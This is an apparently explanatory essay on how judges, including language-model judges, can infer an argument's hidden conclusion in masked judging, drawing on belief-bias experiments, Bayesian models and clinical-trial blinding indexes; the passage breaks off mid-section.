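# Conclusion leakage: when judges can infer the verdict that was hidden from them

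## Why conclusions are hidden from judges, and how they can still be inferred

An argument consists of a claim, called the conclusion, and one or more statements meant to support it, called the premises. In "Some patients die in great pain, so assisted dying should be legal", the first clause is the premise and the second is the conclusion. A conclusion on a disputed question also has a side, meaning that it is for or against something, such as a change in the law. People tend to rate arguments by whether they agree with the conclusion instead of by how well the premises support it. Psychologists call this belief bias, and language models used as judges may have it too. One proposed remedy is masked judging, in which someone removes the conclusion and the judge rates what remains.

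When the conclusion is hidden, the judge still sees the premises, vocabulary and framing, and may be able to work out from them which side the argument is on. Conclusion leakage, or leakage for short, is the information about the hidden side that remains in what the judge sees. Few researchers have masked the conclusions of moral arguments, so most of the evidence on leakage comes from related cases, some much closer than others.

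### Belief bias and its size

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) found that 24 students accepted invalid syllogisms, which are short deductive arguments, 92% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 8% of the time when it was not. *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* (Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues, 2019) found that liberals and conservatives were each better at spotting flaws in the other side's political syllogisms than in their own side's.

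The premises of most moral and political arguments make a conclusion more plausible without deductively proving it, so a judge has to weigh what the premises say and cannot just check the argument's form. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, measured belief bias for such arguments in three experiments. Participants first rated how true they found eight political claims, for instance that abortion should be legal, and then rated the quality of one argument about each claim. In the first two experiments, some arguments gave strong evidence and others were deliberately bad, using circular reasoning or appeals to popularity. Participants could tell the two apart, but agreement with the conclusion affected their ratings more than quality did. The effect of agreement was roughly three times as large in the first experiment,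 according to Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, a news report on the paper.

That multiple depends on how bad the bad arguments are. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) puts it at around 2.5 for the team's earlier work and reports a new run of the task with 152 American adults. Moving from one end of the belief scale to the other shifted a rating by about 1.95 points on a six-point scale. Good arguments beat appeals to authority by 1.45 points, which makes the effect of belief about a third larger than the effect of quality. But good arguments beat internally inconsistent ones by only 0.79 points, which makes the effect of belief two and a half times as large. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot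 Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) found 1.2 points for belief and 0.68 for quality in a replication with 112 people. The belief figures compare someone who finds a claim extremely false with someone who finds it extremely true, so two people with milder views would differ by less. "Three times" is therefore the top of a range that starts a little above one.

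The bias does not seem to be an artifact of the procedure. Stating their beliefs first might have led participants to think those beliefs were relevant to the ratings, but half of them rated the arguments first, and Hedrih reports that the results were the same. In the replication, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues clearly told participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, and belief still had the larger effect. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern outside the United States, among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration.

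These data offer some support for masking. The gap between good and bad arguments was about as wide for congenial arguments, whose conclusion the judge already favours, as for uncongenial ones. Belief therefore does not appear to stop people from telling good arguments from bad, and a mask that removed its influence would leave a useful judgement of quality.

Part of the effect is reasonable, though. Someone with good grounds for thinking a conclusion false has some reason to suspect an argument for it, even before finding the faulty premise. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues concede this and cite a Bayesian model of argument evaluation in which prior belief ought to affect perceived quality. Masking removes the reasonable use of prior belief along with the unreasonable use, which is acceptable when the judge's job is to assess reasoning but not when it is to find out what is true.

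### Taking the conclusion away

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and judge them weaker as a result. This apparent mechanism is part of the case for masking, because a judge who does not know which conclusion an argument supports has no reason to single it out for extra scrutiny.

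The syllogism experiments partly support this. Evans and colleagues had some of their students think aloud. Given an invalid argument for a believable conclusion, students who spoke only about the conclusion accepted it 73% of the time, compared with 54% for students who worked forward from the premises. The bias was smaller in the second group but still large. Because the students chose their own approach, the difference may have had another cause. In *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task*, Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999) tried to steer people's attention by changing whether the premises or the conclusion came first, but this did not alter the influence of belief.

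Masking the conclusion is a stronger step than reordering because the judge never sees the conclusion. It also changes the task, because a judge can't rate how well evidence supports a conclusion without having one in mind. The judge must either supply a conclusion or rate something else, perhaps whether the premises are true or consistent with each other.

Participants in all of these experiments could read the conclusion, but in some of the materials it would have been easy to infer even if it had been masked. One of the arguments that Deans-Browne and colleagues used ends by stating that abortion should be legal in the United States. Without that sentence, the text ends by saying that abortion can be consistent with both a woman's right to bodily autonomy and an unborn child's right to life, and few readers would doubt what the missing conclusion was.

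Two invented arguments show the problem in a familiar dispute and in an unfamiliar one. The first is for legalising assisted dying:

> Some dying patients suffer pain that no drug relieves. The law already allows a competent adult to refuse life-sustaining treatment and die as a result. Therefore assisted dying should be legal.

Without its conclusion it reads:

> Some dying patients suffer pain that no drug relieves. The law already allows a competent adult to refuse life-sustaining treatment and die as a result.

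Neither sentence mentions changing the law, and an opponent could use the second to argue that patients already have enough freedom. But anyone who has followed the dispute has often seen unrelieved pain used to argue for legalisation, and will infer the hidden conclusion from that.

The second argument concerns a hospital with one course of a scarce treatment and two patients who need it equally. The hospital can break the tie by lottery or by waiting time.

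> Patients with good family doctors get onto the waiting list sooner. Whether a patient has a good family doctor depends mostly on where the patient lives. Therefore the hospital should break the tie by lottery.

Without its conclusion:

> Patients with good family doctors get onto the waiting list sooner. Whether a patient has a good family doctor depends mostly on where the patient lives.

Hardly anyone remembers arguments about how hospitals should break ties. A reader can still infer which side the argument supports, because both premises count against waiting time and the only alternative is a lottery. This inference takes a step of reasoning, and the reader may have no preference between the two answers after making it.

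### Four questions about a leaky mask

Whether a mask works can mean several things: whether a judge can name the hidden side when asked, whether the judge infers it unprompted, whether the judge cares which side wins, and whether inferring the hidden side changes the rating.

The simplest way to measure leakage is to ask judges to guess the hidden conclusion. The guess rate is the share who name the correct side, which would be 50% by chance on a two-sided question. But asking can prompt judges to infer a conclusion they had not been thinking about. A judge who is considering whether some pain really does resist every drug may not think about where the argument leads until someone asks, and may then answer correctly. This probably makes little difference for assisted dying, where the conclusion comes to mind without prompting. It could make a large difference for the hospital tie, because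 a judge with forty arguments to grade has no particular reason to work out which tie-breaking rule each one supports.

The judge's stake also matters, meaning how much the judge cares which side wins, whether from prior belief or group loyalty. Saks and Borgida (2026), in *How People Reason About Stare Decisis*, asked American adults to rate the winning argument in two Supreme Court cases. In *Dobbs*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, 57% of conservatives and 12% of liberals called the argument very or extremely strong, a gap of 45 points. In *Loper*, which dealt with federal agencies' power to interpret unclear laws, the figures were 39% and 27%, a gap of 12 points. Participants could see the outcome in both cases, so this is evidence about stake, not masking. The cases also differ in other ways (participants found the *Loper* summary harder to read). Still, if ratings of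 masked arguments behave similarly, a judge who infers the hidden conclusion of the hospital argument may rate it with little bias.

Leakage does harm only when the inference changes the rating. A judge might recognise an argument for assisted dying at once, disagree with it, and still mark it fairly. People are sometimes aware of something without being influenced by it. In a pretest with 129 people, Saks and Borgida found that guessing the study's purpose did not affect participants' decisions about the two cases. The parallel is loose, because guessing a study's purpose is different from inferring which side an argument takes, and nobody guessed the purpose completely.

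A guess rate near chance also doesn't guarantee that ratings are unbiased. Suppose that 20 judges out of 100 recognise a masked argument and the other 80 guess at random. About 60 will guess correctly, close to the 50 expected if nobody recognised it. If those 20 are all committed opponents and each rates the argument one point lower than a neutral judge would, roughly the size of the effect in the data of Deans-Browne and colleagues, the average rating falls by 0.2 points. That is a quarter of the gap they found between good arguments and inconsistent ones.

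To detect such a shift, a researcher has to compare ratings, ideally of a side-swapped pair, which is two versions of an argument that have similar structure and quality but support opposite sides. The third experiment by Deans-Browne and Singmann came close to this. Its inconsistent arguments for the left and for the right used essentially the same sentences in a different order and ended with different conclusions. Hedrih reports that participants on each side preferred the version that supported their side. Because participants could see the conclusions, this preference shows belief bias and cannot show leakage. If the researchers had removed the conclusions and found the same preference, they would have had evidence of harmful leakage.

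### Hiding a conclusion and hiding an author

Much of the evidence on masking concerns hiding who wrote something, rather than what they concluded. Some journals withhold authors' names from reviewers, and some examiners mark scripts by number, to stop judges from favouring a famous university or punishing an unpopular group. The judges can still see every conclusion. Politics has a similar bias. Gampa and colleagues cite an experiment in which committed partisans viewed an identical policy more favourably when they believed that their own party supported it. Removing the party's name would address that bias, but not a reader's dislike of the policy itself.

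Research on political bias often pools bias towards people's beliefs with bias towards their allegiances. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, a meta-analysis of 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants, defines partisan bias as a more favourable view of otherwise identical information when it supports one's beliefs or allegiances. The average effect, a correlation of 0.245, covers both, so it can't be used to estimate how much bias hiding only the conclusion would remove.

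Authors and conclusions are also revealed in different ways. Reviewers can recognise an author by phrasing or citation habits, which an editor can often remove without touching the reasoning. But a judge recognises which side an argument takes from its premises, and removing every premise that points towards the conclusion would leave no argument to rate. Studies of hidden authors can therefore show whether people guess at what is missing and whether their guesses affect their marks, but they are a poor guide to how often people would guess a missing conclusion.

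Debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two copies of a powerful but untrusted model argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal judge as someone with neutral priors who does not know which answer the untrusted model favours. This judge sees both conclusions but not the model's own opinion, which is closer to a fact about the author than to a conclusion. Recchia and colleagues add that judges who cannot see the model's answer may still have a belief about what it is likely to be.

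## Theory: how premises reveal a side, and how much bias survives

Judges can infer a hidden conclusion from at least five cues: the direction in which the premises point, their relevance, their wording, the values they appeal to, and the judge's own knowledge of who usually says such things. Each cue shifts the odds that the argument supports one side. With some simplifying assumptions, one can calculate how confident a judge should be about the hidden side and how much belief bias remains when the mask leaks.

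### Five cues in one argument

The two premises of the masked assisted-dying argument, about unrelieved pain and the right to refuse treatment, can both count in favour of legalisation, and nothing in the text clearly counts against it. An opponent might well admit that some pain resists every drug, but would then explain why the law should stay as it is. A reader who finds no such explanation will suspect that a supporter wrote the text. People draw similar inferences from single sentences. In *Consequential conditionals*, Bonnefon and Hilton (2004) found that when a sentence of the form "if P then Q" links an action to an undesirable outcome, readers infer that nobody will take the action. They also found that the inference is stronger when the outcome is more extreme. Bonnefon, in *A theory of utility conditionals*, attributes such inferences to "decision-theoretic leakage", in which readers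 apply their beliefs about how people usually make decisions to the drawbacks and benefits in the sentence.

Sometimes an argument's form is enough to show which side it supports. Govier, in *The Famous, or Infamous, Slippery Slope*, describes the common argument that legalising assisted suicide will lead to legalising murder. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *Rules, Theories, and Slippery Slopes*, observe that thinkers across the political spectrum use slippery-slope arguments, but always to oppose some change to the status quo. Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016), in *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change*, gave 23 readers 24 of these arguments with the conclusion unstated. One was that legalising voluntary euthanasia would ultimately lead to legalising involuntary euthanasia. Asked what they could infer about the speaker's attitude to the proposal, readers answered that the speaker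 opposed it 76.8% of the time and supported it 0.5% of the time. Otherwise, they mostly paraphrased the argument or wrote that they could infer nothing. When readers named a side, they named the expected one more than 99% of the time, though the question had invited them to look for one. In a second study, the worse an argument's predicted consequences were, the more strongly it tended to imply that the proposal should be rejected (a correlation of 0.85).

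A reader can also ask why the writer mentioned a fact. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation expect each other's contributions to be relevant, and a premise is relevant only to some conclusion. The law on refusing treatment has no obvious connection with unrelieved pain until the reader thinks of a conclusion that would make both relevant. Legalising assisted dying explains the two premises better than keeping the law as it is, because the pain is a reason to let patients end their lives and the law on refusal shows that society already accepts a choice that ends in death. A writer defending the current law could cite the right to refuse treatment as freedom enough, but the pain would count against that conclusion, and the writer never addresses it.

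Logicians call an argument with an unstated part an enthymeme. The reference article *Enthymeme* gives an example that lacks its conclusion: humans are fallible, and after all you are a human. Readers can easily infer that you are fallible. Masking turns every argument into an enthymeme of this kind, which readers are used to completing. O'Keefe, in *Standpoint explicitness and persuasive effect*, notes that an advocate might leave out a conclusion, hoping the audience will be more convinced if it has to "fill in the blanks".

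The way a writer words a fact gives further evidence of their side. Suppose that drugs control the pain of 95% of dying patients. A writer could report that figure, or report that 5% die in pain that no drug relieves. The two statements are logically equivalent, but a supporter of legalisation is more likely to choose the second. Sher and McKenzie show in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that if people with a certain attitude choose wording A over wording B more often than other people do, then by Bayes' rule a listener who hears A should think the attitude more likely than a listener who hears B. They call this information leakage, and use it to argue that someone who reacts differently to "80% survival" and "20% mortality" need not be irrational. An editor could weaken this cue by giving both figures.

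Rewording an argument does less to hide its values, because they are part of the reasons themselves. Here the values are the relief of suffering and the freedom of a competent adult to choose. Opponents more often appeal to the protection of vulnerable people. Govier, for example, reports the fear that legal assisted suicide would devalue the lives of the weak and handicapped. Values are weaker evidence of a side than they seem, because both sides can use the same one. An opponent might argue that a legal option pressures patients and makes their choices less free. Some value words also mean different things to different readers. *On the Rhetorical Effectiveness of Implicit Meaning* gives the example of a politician who promises to restore "family values", which one listener may take as opposition to abortion and another as support for family benefits.

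The remaining cue is the judge's memory of how campaigners talk. A judge who recognises the wording can identify the side without thinking about what the premises support, so two judges can learn different amounts from the same page if one knows the campaigns better. Phrase-based measures of partisanship also rely on each side's characteristic wording. Recognising a campaign also brings in the judge's opinion of the campaigners. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, argue that the strength of an argument should depend on the reliability of its source as well as on its content. A judge who distrusts the campaign may therefore mark the argument down even without strong views on assisted dying.

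### The judge as a Bayesian guesser

A judge who combined these cues perfectly would follow Bayes' rule, starting with the odds that an argument is for legalisation and multiplying them by a likelihood ratio for each cue. The likelihood ratio is how often the cue occurs in arguments for legalisation divided by how often it occurs in arguments against it.

As an invented example, suppose the odds start even and the likelihood ratios are 3 for the direction of the premises, 2 for the wording and 1.5 for the values. If the cues are independent among arguments on the same side, so that the presence of one doesn't change the chance of another, the odds become 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. The strongest cue alone would bring the judge to 75%.

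If an editor replaces the loaded words, the cue that doubled the odds is gone and the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, but the judge is still about 82% sure. Knowledge of the whole batch of essays can cancel even this improvement. If the judge knows that 70% of the essays favour legalisation, the odds are 7 to 3 before the judge reads anything, and the edited essay raises them to 10.5 to 1, or 91%.

Real cues are rarely independent. Writers who describe patients in sympathetic words probably also tend to appeal to the relief of suffering. In the extreme case, the values add nothing once the judge has seen the wording. The odds with all three cues present are then 6 to 1 (86%), and a judge who multiplies all three ratios will be overconfident. Correlation also makes editing less effective. Once the loaded words are gone, the values become informative again, so the odds fall only to 4.5 to 1. The judge's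 confidence drops by four percentage points, compared with eight when the cues were independent. Cues can also make each other more informative. The right to refuse treatment is an ambiguous premise by itself but a much clearer one next to a premise about pain.

An editor can remove loaded words but not the premises, because judges need them. If the direction of the premises alone gives odds of 3 to 1 on the hidden conclusion, no amount of rewording will bring a judge's confidence below 75%. The leakage floor is the leakage that remains when judges see only what they need to do the task. It depends on the task as well as the text. Judges who only had to decide whether each premise was true could see premises one at a time, mixed with premises from other arguments, and would have much less evidence of the conclusion than judges who had to assess them together. Researchers have measured a floor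 of this kind for race-blind charging, in which prosecutors make decisions from case files without information about race.

### How much bias is left

How far does a judge's confidence about the side distort the ratings? What follows is a simple model and not a finding.

Let B be the gap between a judge's ratings of congenial and uncongenial arguments of equal quality when the conclusions are visible. Assume the gap is symmetrical, so a congenial argument gets B/2 more than it would from a neutral judge and an uncongenial one gets B/2 less. Let q be the judge's accuracy in guessing the side of a masked argument, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for certainty.

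The first case is a judge who is calibrated (right 80% of the time when 80% confident) and who shifts ratings in proportion to that confidence. This judge adds (2q − 1) × B/2 when an argument seems congenial, because the probability q that it is congenial is partly offset by the probability 1 − q that it is not, and subtracts the same amount when an argument seems uncongenial. Some of these guesses are wrong, so a congenial argument gets the bonus with probability q and the penalty with probability 1 − q, which multiplies the average shift by (2q − 1) again. The reverse happens to uncongenial arguments, so the remaining gap is B(2q − 1)².

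A less careful judge treats its guess as certain, adding or subtracting the full B/2 each time. Only wrong guesses now reduce the gap, leaving a gap of B(2q − 1).

For B, one can use the 1.2 points that Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues found between people at opposite ends of the belief scale:

| Accuracy of the guess (q) | Gap left by a calibrated judge | Gap left by a judge who treats the guess as certain |
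|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

When judges guess the hidden conclusion with 80% accuracy, the mask removes nearly two thirds of a calibrated judge's bias and 40% of an overconfident judge's. Argument quality had an effect of 0.68 points in the same experiment, so with this mask belief would matter less than quality for the calibrated judge and slightly more for the overconfident one. A mask that leaks a lot can still be useful, especially if judges remember that their guesses may be wrong.

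The table assumes that accuracy is the same for every judge and every argument. If accuracy varies, using its average understates the bias of calibrated judges. Suppose again that 20 judges in 100 recognise an argument and 80 guess at random. Their average accuracy is 0.6, for which the table gives a bias of 0.05 points. But the 20 keep all of their bias and the 80 have none, so the average bias is a fifth of B, or 0.24 points. Estimating q in practice therefore requires knowing how the guesses are distributed, a problem familiar from the blinding indexes of clinical trials.

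Accuracy may also vary with the quality of the argument. Gurcke, Alshomary and Wachsmuth (2021) hypothesise in *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation* that an argument's conclusion can be generated from its premises if the premises are sufficient, meaning that they make it rational to draw the conclusion. If that is right, good arguments probably leak their conclusions more than bad ones. The evidence is thin so far. Their best language model sorted sufficient from insufficient arguments about as well as human experts, but the conclusions it generated contributed little to that result.

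If good arguments reveal their side more often than bad ones, masked judging would introduce a new distortion while reducing the old one. Suppose calibrated judges guess the side with an accuracy of 0.9 for good arguments and 0.6 for bad ones. With B at 1.2, a good congenial argument gains 0.38 points and a bad one gains 0.02. The difference in quality then looks 0.36 points bigger than it is among congenial arguments and 0.36 points smaller among uncongenial ones. Deans-Browne and colleagues found that the difference was about the same for both when conclusions were visible, so the mask would have caused this distortion.

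Working out the side can affect even a judge with no stake in it. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) studies cases in which weak evidence for a claim makes people believe it less. In its model, listeners consider what a speaker would have chosen to say in different circumstances. A speaker who wants to persuade will normally pick the strongest evidence available, so weak evidence suggests there is nothing stronger.

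In one experiment, two contestants each show a judge one of five hidden sticks, and the judge decides whether the sticks' average length is more or less than five inches. The judge knows which answer each contestant wants. Of 723 participants, 67% expected contestants to show their most favourable stick. When these participants saw a stick that only slightly favoured the contestant's answer, their belief in that answer fell to 34.7 on a scale with a neutral point of 50. The other participants' belief stayed at 50.1.

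Masked judging hides the writer's aim, but a judge may guess it. Such a judge might mark down two modest premises about assisted dying, thinking that a campaigner should have had better ones. A judge who has no idea of the aim has no reason to discount the evidence in this way. This discounting is separate from belief bias, and B does not include it.

### What cannot be judged without a conclusion

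Masking has a drawback even when nothing leaks. Informal logicians, who study everyday arguments, commonly require the premises of a good argument to be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. Godden and Zenker (2016), in *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, define these criteria using the probabilities of the conclusion, C, and of all the premises together, R. The premises are acceptable if R is probable enough. They are relevant if they make the conclusion more probable, so that P(C|R) > P(C). They are sufficient if they raise its probability from below a threshold t to at least t, so that P(C|R) ≥ t > P(C).

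The definition of acceptability does not include the conclusion, C, so a masked judge can assess acceptability, for instance by looking up the law on refusing treatment. Relevance and sufficiency both depend on C, so a masked judge has to guess a conclusion to assess them.

A judge who correctly guesses the side may still misjudge the argument. The premises about pain and refusing treatment might be sufficient for legalising assisted dying for patients in their last weeks whose pain nobody can treat. They are plainly not sufficient for legalising it for any adult who asks, yet both conclusions are on the same side. Gurcke and colleagues point out that how much support a conclusion needs depends on how general it is, so a judge who supplies a broader conclusion than the writer had in mind will find the argument worse than it is. *The Problem of Missing Premises* similarly warns that readers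 who are generous in adding conclusions to a text but ungenerous in adding premises will find many fallacies. Masking can also protect a bad conclusion, because a judge cannot object to a claim that is not on the page. One reason O'Keefe gives for valuing explicit conclusions is that they expose an advocate's view to critical scrutiny.

Researchers also dispute how much of the influence of prior belief is an error. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) presents a Bayesian theory in which the strength of an argument depends on its content as well as its form. *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* (Hahn, 2020) illustrates this with the argument that a drug is safe because clinical trials have found no side effects. If nobody has run a trial, the argument is worthless, because the absence of reported side effects is just as likely whether the drug is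 safe or not. After ten trials, the argument is much stronger. The likelihood ratio captures this difference by dividing the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true by its probability if the conclusion is false.

Hahn and Oaksford, in a passage that Godden and Zenker quote, say that an argument's strength depends on prior conviction as well as on this relation between evidence and conclusion. On that definition, two people who agree about the evidence can reasonably disagree about how strong the argument is if one of them found the conclusion more plausible to begin with.

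The obvious reply is that this definition concerns how convinced a person should end up, and a judge of reasoning has a different job. Suppose some evidence is four times as likely if a conclusion is true as if it is false. Someone who thought the conclusion 20% likely should move to 50%, and someone who thought it 80% likely should move to 94%. If strength means final belief, the argument is stronger for the believer. If it means the change in belief, which Godden and Zenker treat as a measure of argument force, the argument is stronger for the doubter, who moves 30 points while the believer moves 14. The likelihood ratio is 4 for both. Hahn notes that some measures factor out the prior, and a judge asked only about support should use one of them.

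Hahn also points out that when arguments are for the same claim, the judge's prior belief in that claim is the same for all of them. There may therefore be less need to hide the conclusion from a judge who only ranks arguments for legalisation against each other, and showing it lets the judge see exactly what the premises are supposed to support. This doesn't help a judge who has to compare arguments from opposite sides.

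Setting prior belief aside is also hard because a person's view of the conclusion affects how credible they find the premises. Suppose a premise is 80% likely to be true if the conclusion is true and 20% likely if it is false. Before looking into the premise itself, someone who thinks the conclusion is 20% likely should think the premise is 32% likely, and someone who thinks the conclusion is 80% likely should think the premise is 68% likely. Similarly, an opponent of legalisation may doubt that much pain is beyond treatment without considering where the argument is heading. Both formulas put the surviving bias at zero for a judge who has no idea which side an argument supports, but this judge would still find one side's premises more credible than the other's, and hiding the conclusion doesn't prevent that.

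## How to check whether masking worked: lessons from clinical trials

In many clinical trials, some patients get a treatment and others get a placebo, without being told which. Researchers call this blinding, and some of them check it by asking patients or doctors to guess who got what. This is a manipulation check, a test of whether a step in an experiment, such as masking, did what it was meant to do. Guess rates from trials are a poor guide to how often judges will guess an argument's hidden conclusion, because a manufacturer can make a placebo that looks and tastes like the drug, while premises nearly always point towards some conclusion. The trials' methods for asking for guesses and interpreting them do carry over.

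### Scoring the guesses

A simple guess rate doesn't specify how to count people who say they don't know. Trial researchers have mostly used two indexes that treat these answers differently. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares them.

The James index, from 1996, gives one number for the whole trial. Let D be the share of people who say they don't know. Among those who do guess, let W be the share who are wrong, and let E be the share who would be wrong if the guesses had nothing to do with the truth. With two treatments,

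James index = [1 + D + (1 − D) × (W − E)/E] / 2,

which simplifies to D + (1 − D) × W/(2E). The index is 0 if everyone guesses correctly, 0.5 if everyone guesses at random, and close to 1 if nearly everyone says "don't know". Researchers usually count anything above 0.5 as successful blinding. Oddly, the index is also 1 if everyone guesses wrong, although people who are always wrong can clearly tell the treatments apart.

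The Bang index, from 2004, scores each treatment separately:

Bang index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone asked.

The index is 1 if everyone guesses right, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone guesses wrong. Researchers often treat values within 0.2 or 0.3 of zero as acceptable.

Suppose 100 judges read masked arguments for legalising assisted dying. If 60 correctly say "for", 15 say "against" and 25 say they don't know, the Bang index is (60 − 15)/100 = 0.45. This could mean serious leakage, or it could mean that the judges say "for" about almost anything they read on the subject. To find out, a researcher needs guesses about arguments on the other side. If 100 judges read masked arguments against legalisation, and 20 correctly say "against", 55 say "for" and 25 say they don't know, the index is (20 − 55)/100 = −0.35. Most judges said "for" whichever side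 they read, so the mask worked much better than it seemed from the first index alone.

The table compares this result with two others that have the same guesses about "for" arguments. The last column applies the earlier model to a committed supporter of legalisation who treats any guess as certain and does not adjust the rating after a "don't know". The remaining gap is the full gap of 1.2 points multiplied by the average of the two Bang indexes.

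| Guesses about "against" arguments (right, wrong, don't know) | Bang index, "for" | Bang index, "against" | James index | Gap left, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 25, 25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 40, 35, 25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 20, 55, 25 | 0.45 | −0.35 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

In the middle row, the James index is 0.5, the value for random guessing, because the "don't know" answers offset an excess of correct guesses. A quarter of the bias still survives. Averaging the separate Bang indexes also loses information. In the bottom row, the supporter adds an average of 0.27 points to "for" arguments and 0.21 to "against" ones. These increases hardly matter if the ratings are used only to rank arguments, but they could matter if each argument has to reach a pass mark.

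Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give a real example of this pattern, a Chinese trial of acupuncture for nerve damage caused by diabetes. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real, for a Bang index of 1. Of the 21 who had sham acupuncture, 19 also guessed that it was real, for an index of −0.81. Nearly everyone in the trial believed the same thing, so anyone who looked only at the treated patients would wrongly conclude that blinding had failed completely.

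In the clinical trial closest to masked judging, cardiologists were not told whether AI or a sonographer had made the initial assessment of a scan. When asked which it was, they answered "don't know" over 40% of the time, and the Bang indexes were only 0.07 and 0.09. The trial hid the author of an assessment rather than a conclusion, but it shows that expert judges can be quite unsure about what they are not told.

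The cutoffs for both indexes are conventions. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* (2012) criticises the indexes for relying on ad hoc parameters and being sensitive to small changes in people's answers. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues recommend paying more attention to confidence intervals than to cutoffs. With 100 judges, a Bang index of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. With 20 judges, the interval would be roughly 0.1 to 0.8, so the mask could be good or nearly useless.

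### When the outcome prompts the guess

Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021) show in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* that patients' correct guesses about their treatment can have very different implications. For example, a patient who guesses that she is on the real antidepressant because her mouth is dry has identified the drug from a side effect, and may now feel better because of that belief. A patient who guesses correctly because he feels better may have identified the drug because it works. Senn (2004), in *Turning a blind eye*, a letter to a medical journal, argued that a successful blinded trial should have "unblinding through efficacy".

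The physician David Sackett argued against testing for blinding on similar grounds. Webster and colleagues recount his example, a stroke-prevention trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone. The doctors had a hunch that sulfinpyrazone would work better, so they assumed that patients who did well were taking it, but aspirin was more effective. Their guesses reflected their expectations about the drugs and the patients' progress, and anyone using them to test blinding could easily have misinterpreted them. Webster and colleagues reply that the guesses are still worth having. Even mistaken beliefs could have biased the results, but only if they differed between the groups of patients.

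Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, found that an outcome can prompt patients to guess which treatment they received, even when the treatment has no effect on that outcome. The treatment was scratching the lining of the womb in the hope of improving fertility, and the placebo was a similar procedure that never entered the womb. Scratching did not change the chance of pregnancy. But among women who guessed at the end of the trial, all nine who had become pregnant after scratching thought they had been scratched, as did five of the eight who had become pregnant after the placebo. Among those who had not become pregnant, 51% of the scratching group and 24% of the placebo group thought they had been scratched. The numbers are small, but some women seem to have credited their pregnancy to the treatment.

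In masked judging, the outcome is the judge's own rating. A judge who finds an argument convincing may assume that it supports the judge's own side, much as the pregnant women assumed that they had received the real treatment. If good arguments are equally common on both sides, a supporter of legalisation who does this will guess "for" more often, whichever side the argument supports. That raises the Bang index for arguments in favour and lowers it for arguments against, and the two changes roughly cancel.

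Judges who already find one side's premises more credible can guess the hidden verdict correctly more often than chance would predict, even without leakage. A judge who supports the verdict may find the premises about unrelieved pain credible, rate them highly, and then guess "for" because the argument seemed good. The guess is correct, but it came after the rating and so can't have biased the rating. A researcher who saw only the guess rate would wrongly blame leakage.

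Leakage can also do little damage. Of the 278 women in the study by Lensen and colleagues, 161 guessed their treatment correctly, 58 guessed wrong and 59 said they didn't know. The Bang index was 0.51 for scratching and 0.23 for the placebo, mainly because scratching hurt more. Yet the researchers found no clear sign that guessing changed the women's behaviour, such as how often they broke the trial's rules. A judge's rating of an argument is probably easier to bias than these behaviours, because it is only an opinion.

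### What the reporting standard asks for

CONSORT is a standard for what authors should report about randomised trials, and more than 400 journals supported it by 2010. An earlier version asked authors to report how well blinding had succeeded, if they had tested this. *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* (Sackett, 2007) cites two reviews in which only 2% and 8% of blinded trials had done so. These tests, and those in another review, found that blinding had succeeded half of the time or less.

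CONSORT then dropped the request. *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010) cited a lack of empirical evidence for the practice and theoretical doubts about whether such tests are valid. The current version has not restored it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that people questioned at the end of a trial often know how the patient has fared, so it is hard to tell failed blinding from a correct assumption that the treatment works. Authors must still describe how they achieved blinding and how similar the treatments were. Those who test for blinding should report the full results and the limitations.

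This objection to testing is weaker for masked arguments. Patients have to take a drug before they can say what it felt like, and by then it may have started to help them. With arguments, a researcher can collect guesses from people who never rate anything. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says that some assessments before a trial may help to reduce the risk of unblinding, and the equivalent for a mask is to try it on a separate group before the judging starts. These people may still form an impression of how good the argument is, but nobody asks them to decide on its quality before they guess.

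### When to ask, and whom

If the judges themselves guess the hidden verdict after rating, their rating can influence the guess. Asking them to guess first can instead influence the rating.

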